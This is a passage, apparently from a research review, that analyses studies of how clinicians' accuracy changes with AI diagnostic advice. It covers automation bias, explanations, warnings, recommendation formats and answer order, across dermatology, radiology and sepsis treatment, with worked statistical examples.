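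All four of those melanomas were invasive, whereas about half of the melanomas in the study were still confined to the top layer of the skin, so weighting these four heavily seems right. But the dermatologists would have sent only two of the four patients to routine follow-up. They chose short-term monitoring for one of the remaining patients and a skin patch test for the other, and either might have caught the cancer later. The AI's score was also above its warning threshold for three of the four, so it gave the dermatologists no clear reason to leave those three alone.

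The only benefit the study could find was sparing patients a biopsy. Because a dermatologist had already decided to biopsy every lesion, the AI had no chance to catch a melanoma that the dermatologist would have left in place.

Whether a skin cancer device does more good than harm can depend on how much weight is given to finding a cancer relative to avoiding a needless biopsy. DermaSensor, a device for doctors who are not dermatologists, had a sensitivity of 95.5% in its main trial, compared with 83% for primary care physicians, according to *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care*. Its specificity was only 20.7%. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 suspicious lesions are cancers, and that doctors using the device match its sensitivity but send an additional 10% of the harmless lesions for biopsy. They find 12.5 more cancers and order 90 more needless biopsies, so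 their accuracy falls by almost eight percentage points. The device does more harm than good if finding a cancer counts as much as avoiding 4 needless biopsies (50 − 90), but it is clearly worthwhile if finding a cancer counts as much as avoiding 19 (237.5 − 90).

Apart from the two sensitivities, these inputs are invented, and the device's sensitivity is not that of a doctor who uses it. A single weight is also too crude for a device that looks for three kinds of skin cancer, because a delay usually does less harm with a basal cell carcinoma than with a melanoma. Since the weight can change the conclusion, a hospital should set it before seeing the results, by asking its dermatologists and some of its patients at what risk of cancer they would want a biopsy.

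## Finding out which clinicians are helped and which are misled

A tool's net effect is an average over clinicians as well as cases, so a tool that helps clinicians overall can still make some of them perform worse. CORA seems to have done little of this harm. Chanda and colleagues report that 37 of its 46 physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found much less even effects. In the study, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings on chest X-rays, such as a rib fracture, with and without an AI's estimates. A radiologist's error was the distance between their probability and the reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. With AI advice, the average error fell by 0.47 points in the half of radiologists who benefited most and rose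 by 0.36 points in the other half. The average change across all radiologists was close to zero, which on its own would suggest that the advice had no effect. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so most of these changes are small. But when radiologists estimated the probability that an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect of AI advice on individual radiologists ranged from a 5.6-point fall in error to an 8.9-point rise.

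Some of that spread is luck, because sorting people by their results always produces a better half and a worse half. Yu and colleagues first pulled each radiologist's result towards the group average to allow for this, but a clear difference between the halves remained.

A hospital testing its own staff has a harder time telling harm from chance. Suppose a clinician with 80% accuracy reads 30 cases without advice and 30 others with it. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 10 percentage points, so a clinician whom the tool doesn't affect could easily seem to lose 10 points. Reducing the margin of error to five points either way would take nearly 500 cases with advice and as many without, so comparing groups is usually more practical.

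### How to split the results

Researchers should group clinicians by something the hospital can know before it hands out the tool, such as years of experience, specialty, confidence or unaided accuracy. For each group, they should report cases with right and wrong AI answers separately, because skill affects both the gains and the losses.

An expert who is right 90% of the time and keeps 90% of those answers when the AI is wrong loses 9 percentage points of accuracy. A novice who is right 40% of the time and keeps 80% of those answers loses 8. The expert is harder to mislead but loses slightly more because they have more right answers to lose. If both accept half of the AI's corrections, the expert gains 5 points and the novice gains 30.

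Overall accuracy can also make a group look better at judging the AI's advice than it is. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) reports a test with 81 orthopaedic physicians in three tiers of experience. Without the AI, the tiers' average scores ranged from 56.2% to 65.4%. With it, they ranged from 72.7% to 76.0%, so the gap shrank from 9.2 points to 3.3. The paper describes this as a compression of the experience gap. But the gap would shrink by the same amount if everyone took the AI's answer 64% of the time, whatever they thought of it, because 36% of the original gap would remain. The narrower gap is good for the residents' patients as long as the AI is right, but we can't tell from it whether the residents would notice a mistake.

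### Why the weakest readers can seem to gain most

Sorting clinicians by unaided accuracy can also mislead, because chance affects their scores. Suppose two radiologists both get 80% of cases right in the long run, but on ten unaided cases one happens to get six right and the other all ten. With an AI that has no effect on their accuracy, both can expect to get about eight of the next ten right. The AI would then seem to have raised the apparently weaker radiologist's accuracy by 20 percentage points and lowered the other's by 20.

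Yu and colleagues showed the effect in their own data. When they used the same cases to measure skill and benefit, each extra point of unaided error went with about 0.3 points more benefit. When they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, a method called split sampling, they could no longer distinguish the relationship from zero. Yan and colleagues took a similar precaution in the PanDerm experiment, grouping clinicians by their scores on earlier levels of the game. A claim that a tool "helps the weakest most" deserves little trust if researchers used the same answers to identify the weakest clinicians and to measure how much the tool helped them.

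### What predicted benefit among radiologists

Yu and colleagues tested three traits that a hospital could look up: more than six years of experience, specialization in chest radiology, and previous use of AI tools. None of these, alone or combined, predicted who would benefit. The radiologists who were predicted to benefit more by the combined model improved by 0.07 points, and those predicted to benefit less improved by 0.09. Both figures are uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate link between these traits and benefit.

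The size of the AI's error affected radiologists' accuracy far more than any characteristic of the radiologists did. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error grew by 16.8 points. AI errors that large occurred in only 371 of more than 170,000 readings.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), a newer analysis of the same dataset, suggests that confidence may matter. Martin used all 227 radiologists and converted their probabilities into yes-or-no answers, of which 90.1% were right without AI and 90.6% with it. Martin also measured calibration, or how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time is well calibrated if they are 91% sure on average, but overconfident if they are 98% sure.

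Radiologists who were less accurate by one standard deviation gained 0.69 points more from the AI than equally well-calibrated colleagues, and those who were better calibrated by one standard deviation gained 0.49 points more than equally accurate colleagues. Without accounting for calibration, the extra gain linked to lower accuracy was only about half as large, at 0.34 points, and could be due to chance. This is because accurate radiologists also tended to be well calibrated. Their accuracy left them less to gain, but their calibration probably helped them judge when to take advice.

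By these estimates, the main concern is accurate radiologists who misjudge their own certainty. A radiologist one standard deviation above average in accuracy and one below average in calibration would lose about 0.7 points with the AI. This result is tentative because the link with calibration could be due to chance when Martin measures calibration within ten bands of confidence, and neither link is clear in a subset of 140 radiologists. The predicted differences are also tiny compared with the variation between cases, so they wouldn't help a department decide who should have the tool.

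### Lay people, students and physicians diagnosing skin disease

Qualified radiologists differ much less from one another than physicians do from people with no medical training. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether medical training protects people from wrong advice. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

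The 623 lay participants decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a mole. The AI was right on ten of them. The 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of typing up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with help from an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases. The AI was right on an average of 9.5 of their photographs. The 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians, which allowed a comparison of two levels of training.

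Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis with one of four displays:

- the AI's confidence and nothing else;
- a heat map of the regions that influenced the AI;
- similar images with the same diagnosis;
- a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older language model that can process images.

The researchers used GPT-4V only to explain the classifier's diagnoses. They gave it each diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked for reasons visible in the photograph, so it had to justify the wrong diagnoses too. They also randomly assigned participants either to answer before seeing the AI's output or to see it from the start. Those who saw it from the start answered a second time after it had disappeared.

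AI advice raised the lay participants' accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the changes in percentage points and the break-even error rates that follow from them.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 37% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 38% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 39% |
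| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 39% |

Wrong advice with a written explanation lowered lay people's accuracy by 21.1 points, more than any other display. The same display produced the largest gain when the AI was right, and it came out ahead overall because the AI was right on five images out of six. The break-even error rate, at which losses from wrong advice cancel gains from right advice, hardly differs between displays. Written explanations apparently made people follow the AI more often without making them any better, or much worse, at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

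The text seldom contained anything made up. In one case the classifier had labeled an unusual mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V correctly wrote that its two halves did not match. Irregular moles can look like that too, but a lay person would have no way of knowing that.

### Did the physicians resist, or have little to lose?

Without AI advice, the physicians' first-listed diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases. AI advice raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. Knowing only the AI's confidence helped them most (25.8 points) and written explanations helped least (17.7 points), although this difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by about two points at most, whatever the display. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's mistakes.

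They might be, but an accuracy of 11.5% can't fall by more than 11.5 points. About half of the physicians gave an answer before seeing the AI's. If they saw an average of 2.5 wrong AI answers each, they had only about 22 right answers between them that the AI could have changed. With the confidence-only display, lay participants' accuracy fell by about a fifth from its unaided level. The same proportional fall among physicians would be about 2.4 points, which would be hard to detect in so small a sample. Accuracy also wouldn't change if a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, even if the new one led to a more harmful treatment.

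A group of hospital clinicians with higher baseline accuracy did worse when the AI was mostly wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians, with a median of five years in practice, to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. On questions where nearly all the AI's predictions were wrong, accuracy fell from 62% without the AI to 50% with it, also a loss of about a fifth of the right answers.

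Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training. This doesn't fit well with physicians whose own diagnosis was wrong almost nine times in ten. Caution may explain more, because physicians often seem to have added the AI's suggestion below their own. The share of cases in which the right diagnosis appeared anywhere among their three diagnoses rose by 43.5 points, twice the rise for the first-listed diagnosis. Ranking the AI's suggestion lower limits the damage when it is wrong, but it also means physicians benefit less from correct suggestions. The AI was right on about 79% of the images, while the physicians, with its help, put the right disease first on 33%.

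The comparison with medical students should be more informative because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues counted participants as "deferential" if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. After adjustment for other differences, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. It was 7.3 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

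This measure mixes deference with weak diagnostic skill. A physician who ignored the AI and was right on 11.5% of images would miss two particular images 78% of the time (0.885²), and would then count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had lower unaided accuracy (65.8%, against 72.5% for the others), because people who diagnose poorly are more likely to be wrong where the AI is wrong, even if it doesn't influence them.

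Columbia DBMI's article also states that resilience rose directly with clinical experience, but the study's supplement doesn't show a steady rise. Compared with people with one to three years of experience, the deferential share was 16 percentage points lower among those with 10 to 20 years, but only 3 points lower among those with more than 20. The second estimate is so uncertain that the true difference could be more than 20 points in either direction.

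Seeing the AI's answer first made no detectable difference to final accuracy among lay people or physicians. The share of deferential participants was higher when the AI's answer came first, by 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which chance could explain, and by 19 points among physicians who read written explanations. The 19-point difference amounts to three or four people, because the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions.

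### Students who could only guess

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, studied people with even less to rely on. Their 111 medical students had not yet begun their main clinical rotations. Each answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam, with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives the results:

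| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation's choice | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence on a three-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that for such novices the harm from false explanations is larger and more robust than the benefit from correct ones. The harm is clear, but the students without explanations did about as well as people guessing among five options, who would get 20% right and put a quarter of their wrong answers on each wrong option. The misleading explanations therefore steered people who were already guessing toward a wrong answer, more than they overturned medical knowledge.

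It is harder to understand why the correct explanations didn't help. Students given misleading explanations chose the promoted answer about 64% of the time (91% of their answers were wrong, and 70% of those were the promoted one). If students had followed correct explanations as readily, they would have got about 64% right, not 23%. Perhaps the misleading explanations supported one option more directly, although both kinds were similar in length and format. Until someone explains the difference, it would be rash to conclude that correct AI advice doesn't help beginners.

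Both kinds of explanation made students more confident. Students who read misleading ones were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers, so they lacked the doubt about wrong answers that might have led them to ask a supervisor for help. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, contrast the trial with a year-long survey of 372 senior students who used AI under supervision. In the survey, students who used AI more tended to rate their own critical thinking higher. Supervision or the students' seniority might explain the contrast, and self-rated critical thinking doesn't measure whether students catch an AI's mistakes.

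### When experience protects

| Study | Effect of experience or training | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, brain scans | False AI marks misled inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones | Three readers in each group |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Very experienced readers did better with wrong suggestions, but still much worse than with right ones | No baseline without AI |
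| Xu and colleagues, skin photographs | Wrong advice hurt lay people but not physicians | Different tasks; physicians had little to lose |
| Tschandl and colleagues, skin images | Corrupted advice misled raters at every level | Mostly implausible errors |
| Yu and colleagues, chest X-rays | Years of experience did not predict benefit | All were qualified radiologists |
| Barrit and colleagues, neurocritical care | No clear protection | The AI was set up to mislead |

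Experience seems to protect clinicians from wrong AI advice when it has taught them the specific task and they can see the evidence against the AI's answer. A radiologist who has looked at thousands of brain arteries can inspect the spot the AI marked and see that there is no aneurysm. Ten years in general practice protect a doctor much less when the AI misdiagnoses a rare rash. Among people who all do the same specialized work, years of practice are a poor measure of skill. The neurocritical care experiment showed that a persuasive adviser can also mislead experienced clinicians.

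Experience can also make clinicians reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for early cancer in Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI had agreed with, and less likely to correct a wrong one with the AI's help. The same distrust may explain why the experienced dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues accepted only 10% of the AI's corrections.

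*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues that both the gains and the risks of AI advice fall mainly on junior doctors. Its evidence for the risk is the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which did not measure harm separately from gain. The pneumothorax paper also reports that emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle collapsed lungs, so reserving a tool for juniors could deprive some seniors of help they need.

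Yu and colleagues recommend measuring how radiologists respond to a tool under realistic conditions before deciding who should have it. This is feasible for groups. Suppose juniors keep 65% of their right answers when the AI is wrong and seniors keep 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a hospital needs about 70 readings in each group in which the radiologist is right at first and then gets wrong advice. If unaided accuracy is 70%, ten juniors and ten seniors could provide these by each reading ten cases with planted AI errors, mixed in with many more cases on which the AI is right. The hospital would need more readers if a few people in each group account for most of the switches from right to wrong answers.

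## Choosing what the clinician sees and when

If a hospital finds that the tool easily misleads its junior doctors, it can try changing the display before taking the tool away. The tool can show the same prediction alone or among several options, with or without reasons and warnings, and before or after the doctor has given an answer. These choices can affect whether the tool helps. In the skin experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, the same neural network raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points with one display and not at all with two others.

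### One recommendation or several options

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, compared three formats on cases where the AI's advice was often poor. Physicians had to decide how much intravenous fluid to give patients with sepsis and whether to give them vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

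The software looks up the 100 past cases most similar to the current patient and sorts them by treatment. Four fluid options and three vasopressor options make twelve possible plans. The software calculates the in-hospital death rate for each plan and recommends the one with the lowest rate. If the 100 cases were evenly divided among the plans, each estimate would be based on about eight patients, and a single death would change it by about 12 percentage points.

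In the records of 6,928 patients, the AI's plans were associated with better outcomes than the doctors' own decisions. The advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, where doctors would most want advice. Among patients with abnormal results in at least five of eight groups of measurements, for example, the estimate slightly favoured the doctors, though chance could explain that.

The researchers therefore wrote six complex vignettes from real patients' records. Between October and December 2025, 228 US critical care physicians each worked through four to six of them, choosing among 14 to 16 plans per patient. Five sepsis specialists had rated every plan from 1 to 7 without seeing the AI's advice, and a choice counted as optimal if no other plan for that patient had a higher rating. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one format and gave each of them one randomly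 chosen case without AI.

| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format differed significantly from working without AI. The single recommendation came closest, with odds of an optimal choice 1.69 times as high as without AI, but the p-value was 0.077 after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.58 excludes 1, but it apparently doesn't include that correction. The experiment was also rather small for detecting such a difference. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 47.1% to 56.3% requires about 460 decisions with AI and 460 without, and this experiment had only 225 without.

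Clinicians made significantly better decisions with the single recommendation than with the options to avoid, and their odds of an optimal choice were about twice as high. Even this difference was barely significant in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which used the full seven-point ratings (odds ratio 1.46, p = 0.049). They switched to counting optimal choices because those are easier to interpret.

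Sivaraman and colleagues emphasize that physicians did far better with the recommendation than the 31.8% they would have reached by always following it, but so did physicians with no AI. A hospital deciding whether to install the tool should compare the two physician results, 56.3% and 47.1%.

### How physicians improved on weak advice

The twelve plans form a grid, with fluid decisions along one side and vasopressor decisions along the other. The researchers called a plan "adjacent" if it matched the AI's recommendation on one decision and was one step away on the other. Suppose the AI recommends no fluid and no vasopressor, while the specialists prefer no fluid and one vasopressor. A physician who accepts the AI's fluid decision but adds one vasopressor ends up with the specialists' preferred plan. This seems to have happened fairly often, as physicians tended to accept the fluid advice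 and adjust the vasopressors.

Physicians with a single recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% of decisions without AI. What happened to adjacent plans depended on how good the recommendation was:

| Quality of the recommendation | Adjacent plans without AI | Adjacent plans with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

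When the recommendation was poor, adjacent plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away, so moving to them improved decisions. The rise from 25.5% to 38.8% could by itself be due to chance, but the difference between the two rows could not.

Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". They think a recommendation that clashed with the physician's own plan made the physician reconsider the case and then borrow part of the advice. Some comments support this, but only seven of the 158 physicians who commented wrote that the AI made them think harder or look at the case again. Five of those seven had seen the single recommendation.

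A simpler process could produce the same pattern without any physician noticing that the advice is poor. Every physician might move one step from their own plan towards the AI's, whether the advice is good or bad. With good advice, about half of the physicians would have been one step away already, so this move would put them on the recommended plan and lower the share of adjacent plans. With poor advice, most would have been further away, so the move would bring many of them next to the recommended plan and raise that share.

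The difference matters for other tools. If physicians spot and correct poor advice, they should still do well when the AI is badly wrong. But if they just move their plans partway toward whatever the AI suggests, they do well only when it is nearly right, and advice that is wrong by several steps would lead them away from good plans.

The experiment can't settle this because physicians made only one decision per case. The researchers never observed a physician changing a plan, and inferred the changes by comparing decisions made with and without AI. The percentages also imply that the single recommendation was optimal for two of the six patients, so all the findings about poor recommendations come from the other four.

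### When a list helps

The longer formats gave physicians more freedom but did not protect them as the researchers had expected. Physicians who saw options to consider chose one of the listed plans in 38.5% of decisions, up from 15.6% without AI, and were no more selective when the list was poor. When the options to avoid included good plans, physicians chose those plans in 4.1% of decisions, down from 15.5%. One physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and 23 said they would rather be told what to do than what not to do.

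Lists did better in a different kind of test. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) asked 402 US primary care physicians in May 2024 whether they would stay with an existing plan or switch to a suggested alternative. The physicians switched in 44.0% of decisions when offered one alternative and in 62.1% when offered two or more. For a patient who wanted more of an opioid painkiller, the share of physicians choosing an anti-inflammatory drug instead rose from 30.5% to 56.4%. A third or fourth alternative made no further difference.

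But no AI made these suggestions, and the researchers had picked appropriate drugs with similar benefits and risks, so a physician couldn't choose badly from the list. In the sepsis cases, by contrast, most of the listed plans were not optimal. A list probably works well for moving doctors away from a habit when every option is acceptable, but less well for helping them find the one right answer.

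The five ranked diagnoses in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues had a similar weakness. Radiologists repeated GPT-4's wrong first diagnoses about two and a half times as often with this list as with a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. This can only be part of the explanation, because radiologists who kept to the list could still have found the right diagnosis in some cases. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the right one was second on the list. Many radiologists seem to have trusted the ranking.

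In this experiment, the last three of the five diagnoses were never right, because the correct answer was either in the first two places or not on the list. Twenty cases are too few to show that two is always the right number to display, but a designer who wants to show five should check how often the last few are right.

The skin experiment also showed a list, which gave a probability for each of the seven diagnoses the rater could choose, and it worked well. The percentages showed whether the second diagnosis was a serious possibility or a remote one. For the patch on the shoulder, a screen that showed only "mole" would hide a 27% chance of melanoma. GPT-4's list was ranked but gave no probabilities, and the options in the sepsis experiment seemed about equally good to at least some physicians. This may be why those two lists helped less, although no experiment has compared the same list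 with and without probabilities.

### Explanations that helped and explanations that did not

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. The experiment gives little support to regulators' hope that clinicians would catch an AI's mistakes if they could see how it reached its answer. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, using each patient's history, test results and chest X-ray.

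Each participant first judged two cases without AI, and average accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw six cases with an AI's ratings. In three, the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and in the other three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. Half of the participants also saw a heat map colouring the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

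| Change from accuracy without AI | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat map recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Yet when the model used age as a clue to pneumonia, the heat maps clearly highlighted the patient's bones, whose density declines with age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

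The clinicians may not have known how to read the heat map. Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both what an explanation shows and what it implies about the model. A heat map shows which parts of the image the model used, but not how it used them, so someone who sees a coloured collarbone could conclude either that the model is relying on the wrong area or that it has detected something there that people miss.

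Heat maps don't seem to add much for specialists either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and practice could account for it, since the neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

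Spitzer and colleagues got a more encouraging result with written explanations. They studied 101 radiologists in four groups of 23 to 30. The group that saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher on diagnostic accuracy than the group without AI (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than the group given almost no explanation (0.3 to 14.2).

It is tempting to conclude that written explanations work and heat maps don't, but the two experiments differ in several other ways.

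| | Jabbour and colleagues (2023) | Spitzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Hospital clinicians who were not radiologists | Radiologists |
| Explanation | Heat map | Written reasoning |
| AI's mistakes | Planted and systematic | GPT-4's own |
| Share of AI answers that were wrong | Half of the cases came from a biased model | 20% with reasoning, 25% without |
| Did asking for an explanation change the AI's answer? | No | Yes |

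GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, so the 12.2 points mostly measure the effect of correct advice. Jabbour and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice separately, and the two experiments mostly agree on it. The radiologists repeated GPT-4's mistakes about as often with its full reasoning as with almost none, so the reasoning didn't protect them either.

Asking GPT-4 to reason changed some of its answers, so the groups of radiologists also received somewhat different diagnoses. To remove this effect, Spitzer and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without AI. The reasoning no longer had a significant advantage over the other formats. The researchers point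 out that this analysis leaves out the cases where the format most affected GPT-4's answers. It is still the right comparison for judging whether reading the reasoning helps, although it has few cases. When the researchers instead adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage of reasoning over the short answer and the ranked list also became uncertain.

The experiments described earlier also suggest that explanations mainly increase how much clinicians rely on the AI. Lay people in the study by Xu and colleagues followed the AI more often when they saw written explanations, whether it was right or wrong. Physicians who believed a citation from CORA accepted more of both good and bad advice. Greater reliance is useful if clinicians rely on the AI too little, like the dermatologists who accepted only 10% of corrections, but risky if the tool is often wrong.

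### Warnings

A warning should make people rely on the AI less. The simplest kind tells users that the AI can be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such a warning in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants judged whether a patient had a fictitious disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in a tissue sample. An AI helped them with the first 60 samples, and they judged another 25 alone.

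In the first experiment, some people learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. Although these statements are equivalent, people who read about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and were less likely to repeat the AI's characteristic mistake once the AI was gone. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also worked. In the third, people who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

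The task makes AI look bad because people could do it well alone and had little to gain from help. But it shows that a warning can be insufficient even when the AI's mistakes are easy to see. The medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues also knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong, but missed most of the errors that the system failed to flag. The effect of wording is also uncertain. Vicente and Matute cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song, in which people accepted less advice once they knew how accurate the AI was, however the figure was worded.

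A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it gives the clinician no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tried to overcome this weakness in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. All the physicians worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw what the researchers call a nudge.

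The nudge had two parts, according to the trial's registration. At the top of the panel was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. Next to each recommendation was a traffic light, which the researchers set by asking three language models how confident they were in that recommendation and averaging the answers:

- red, if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy;
- orange, if it was above that but below 100%;
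- green, only if it was 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the three models score one of its recommendations at 95%, 90% and 80%. The average is 88%, which is below 90%, so the light is red. The physician should then check the recommendation with particular care, though it may well be right.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, planted errors in three of six vignettes lowered scores by 14 points. The two trials may have used different vignettes and AI models, but an improvement of this size would be worth having.

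A warning can also discourage physicians from following a good recommendation. The 7.6 points are an average over three vignettes with correct advice and three with flawed advice, so they don't show separately what the nudge did when the advice was right. The effects on the two kinds of vignette must add up to 15.2 points. The table shows what this would mean for a tool that is wrong in 10% of cases, assuming that the effects stay the same.

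| Effect when the advice is right | Effect when the advice is wrong | Net effect if 10% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| +3 points | +12.2 points | +3.9 points |
| 0 points | +15.2 points | +1.5 points |
| −3 points | +18.2 points | −0.9 points |

A loss of about two points on correct advice would cancel the whole benefit. Nobody would notice so small a loss in the trial itself, where half of the advice was wrong. A hospital therefore can't assume that the nudge would improve decisions with a tool that is usually right, and it should ask for separate results on the nudge's effect when the advice is correct and when it is wrong.

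The lights may also have worked unusually well because the errors were planted. Other language models have a fair chance of detecting a mistake inserted into a good recommendation. ChatGPT's own mistakes are harder to catch, because models often make errors on the same cases and one of the three judging models was GPT-5.1 itself. If all three share the mistake, the light could be orange or even green, which might be worse than no light because the physician would take it as confirmation.

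The word "nudge" is also slightly misleading. Physicians with the traffic light had three language models' opinions on each recommendation, which the others lacked. Some may have done better because of that information rather than because they checked more carefully. This hardly matters to a hospital as long as the lights are accurate, but a vendor can't expect the same result from copying the colours if they are based on a poor measure of confidence.

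A warning can also be based on the patient's data. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest flagging complex cases, where their software gave worse advice. The software can identify these cases in advance, so the flag wouldn't depend on another model detecting the mistake. The researchers haven't tested whether flagging improves decisions.

### Before or after the clinician's answer

A doctor who has to answer before seeing the AI's advice looks at the patch of skin without being influenced by it, and has an answer of her own, such as "mole", to compare with the AI's "melanoma". But people don't like changing their answers. In *Who Goes First?*, veterinary radiologists who answered first changed only 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed, so they missed nearly all of the possible benefit of the AI's advice.

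Neither *Who Goes First?* nor the study by Xu and colleagues found a clear difference in accuracy between the two orders. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions helped if they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards.

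The clinician-first order doesn't prevent people from benefiting. The skin raters and the physicians using CORA both improved by more than 11 points after answering first, while the dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues, who also answered first, improved by one point. Acceptance of correct advice can be 64% or 10% with the same order, so something else must matter more, perhaps how much the clinicians trust the tool or how sure they are of themselves.

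A better reason to have clinicians answer before they see the advice is that this leaves a record of their first answer, so a hospital can count corrections and harmful reversals in daily use, as researchers do in experiments. The sepsis experiment recorded only final answers, so its researchers couldn't tell whether physicians had fixed errors in the advice or just moved towards it.

Sometimes the clinician can't make a diagnosis before seeing the advice. A sepsis alert is useful because it draws attention to a patient nobody was thinking about, so asking for a diagnosis first would defeat its purpose. Language models add another problem, because the experiment by Lopez and colleagues showed that a model may repeat the clinician's opinion. A designer can avoid this by giving the model only the facts of the case, asking the clinician for a diagnosis separately, and then showing both diagnoses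 side by side.

### What to choose

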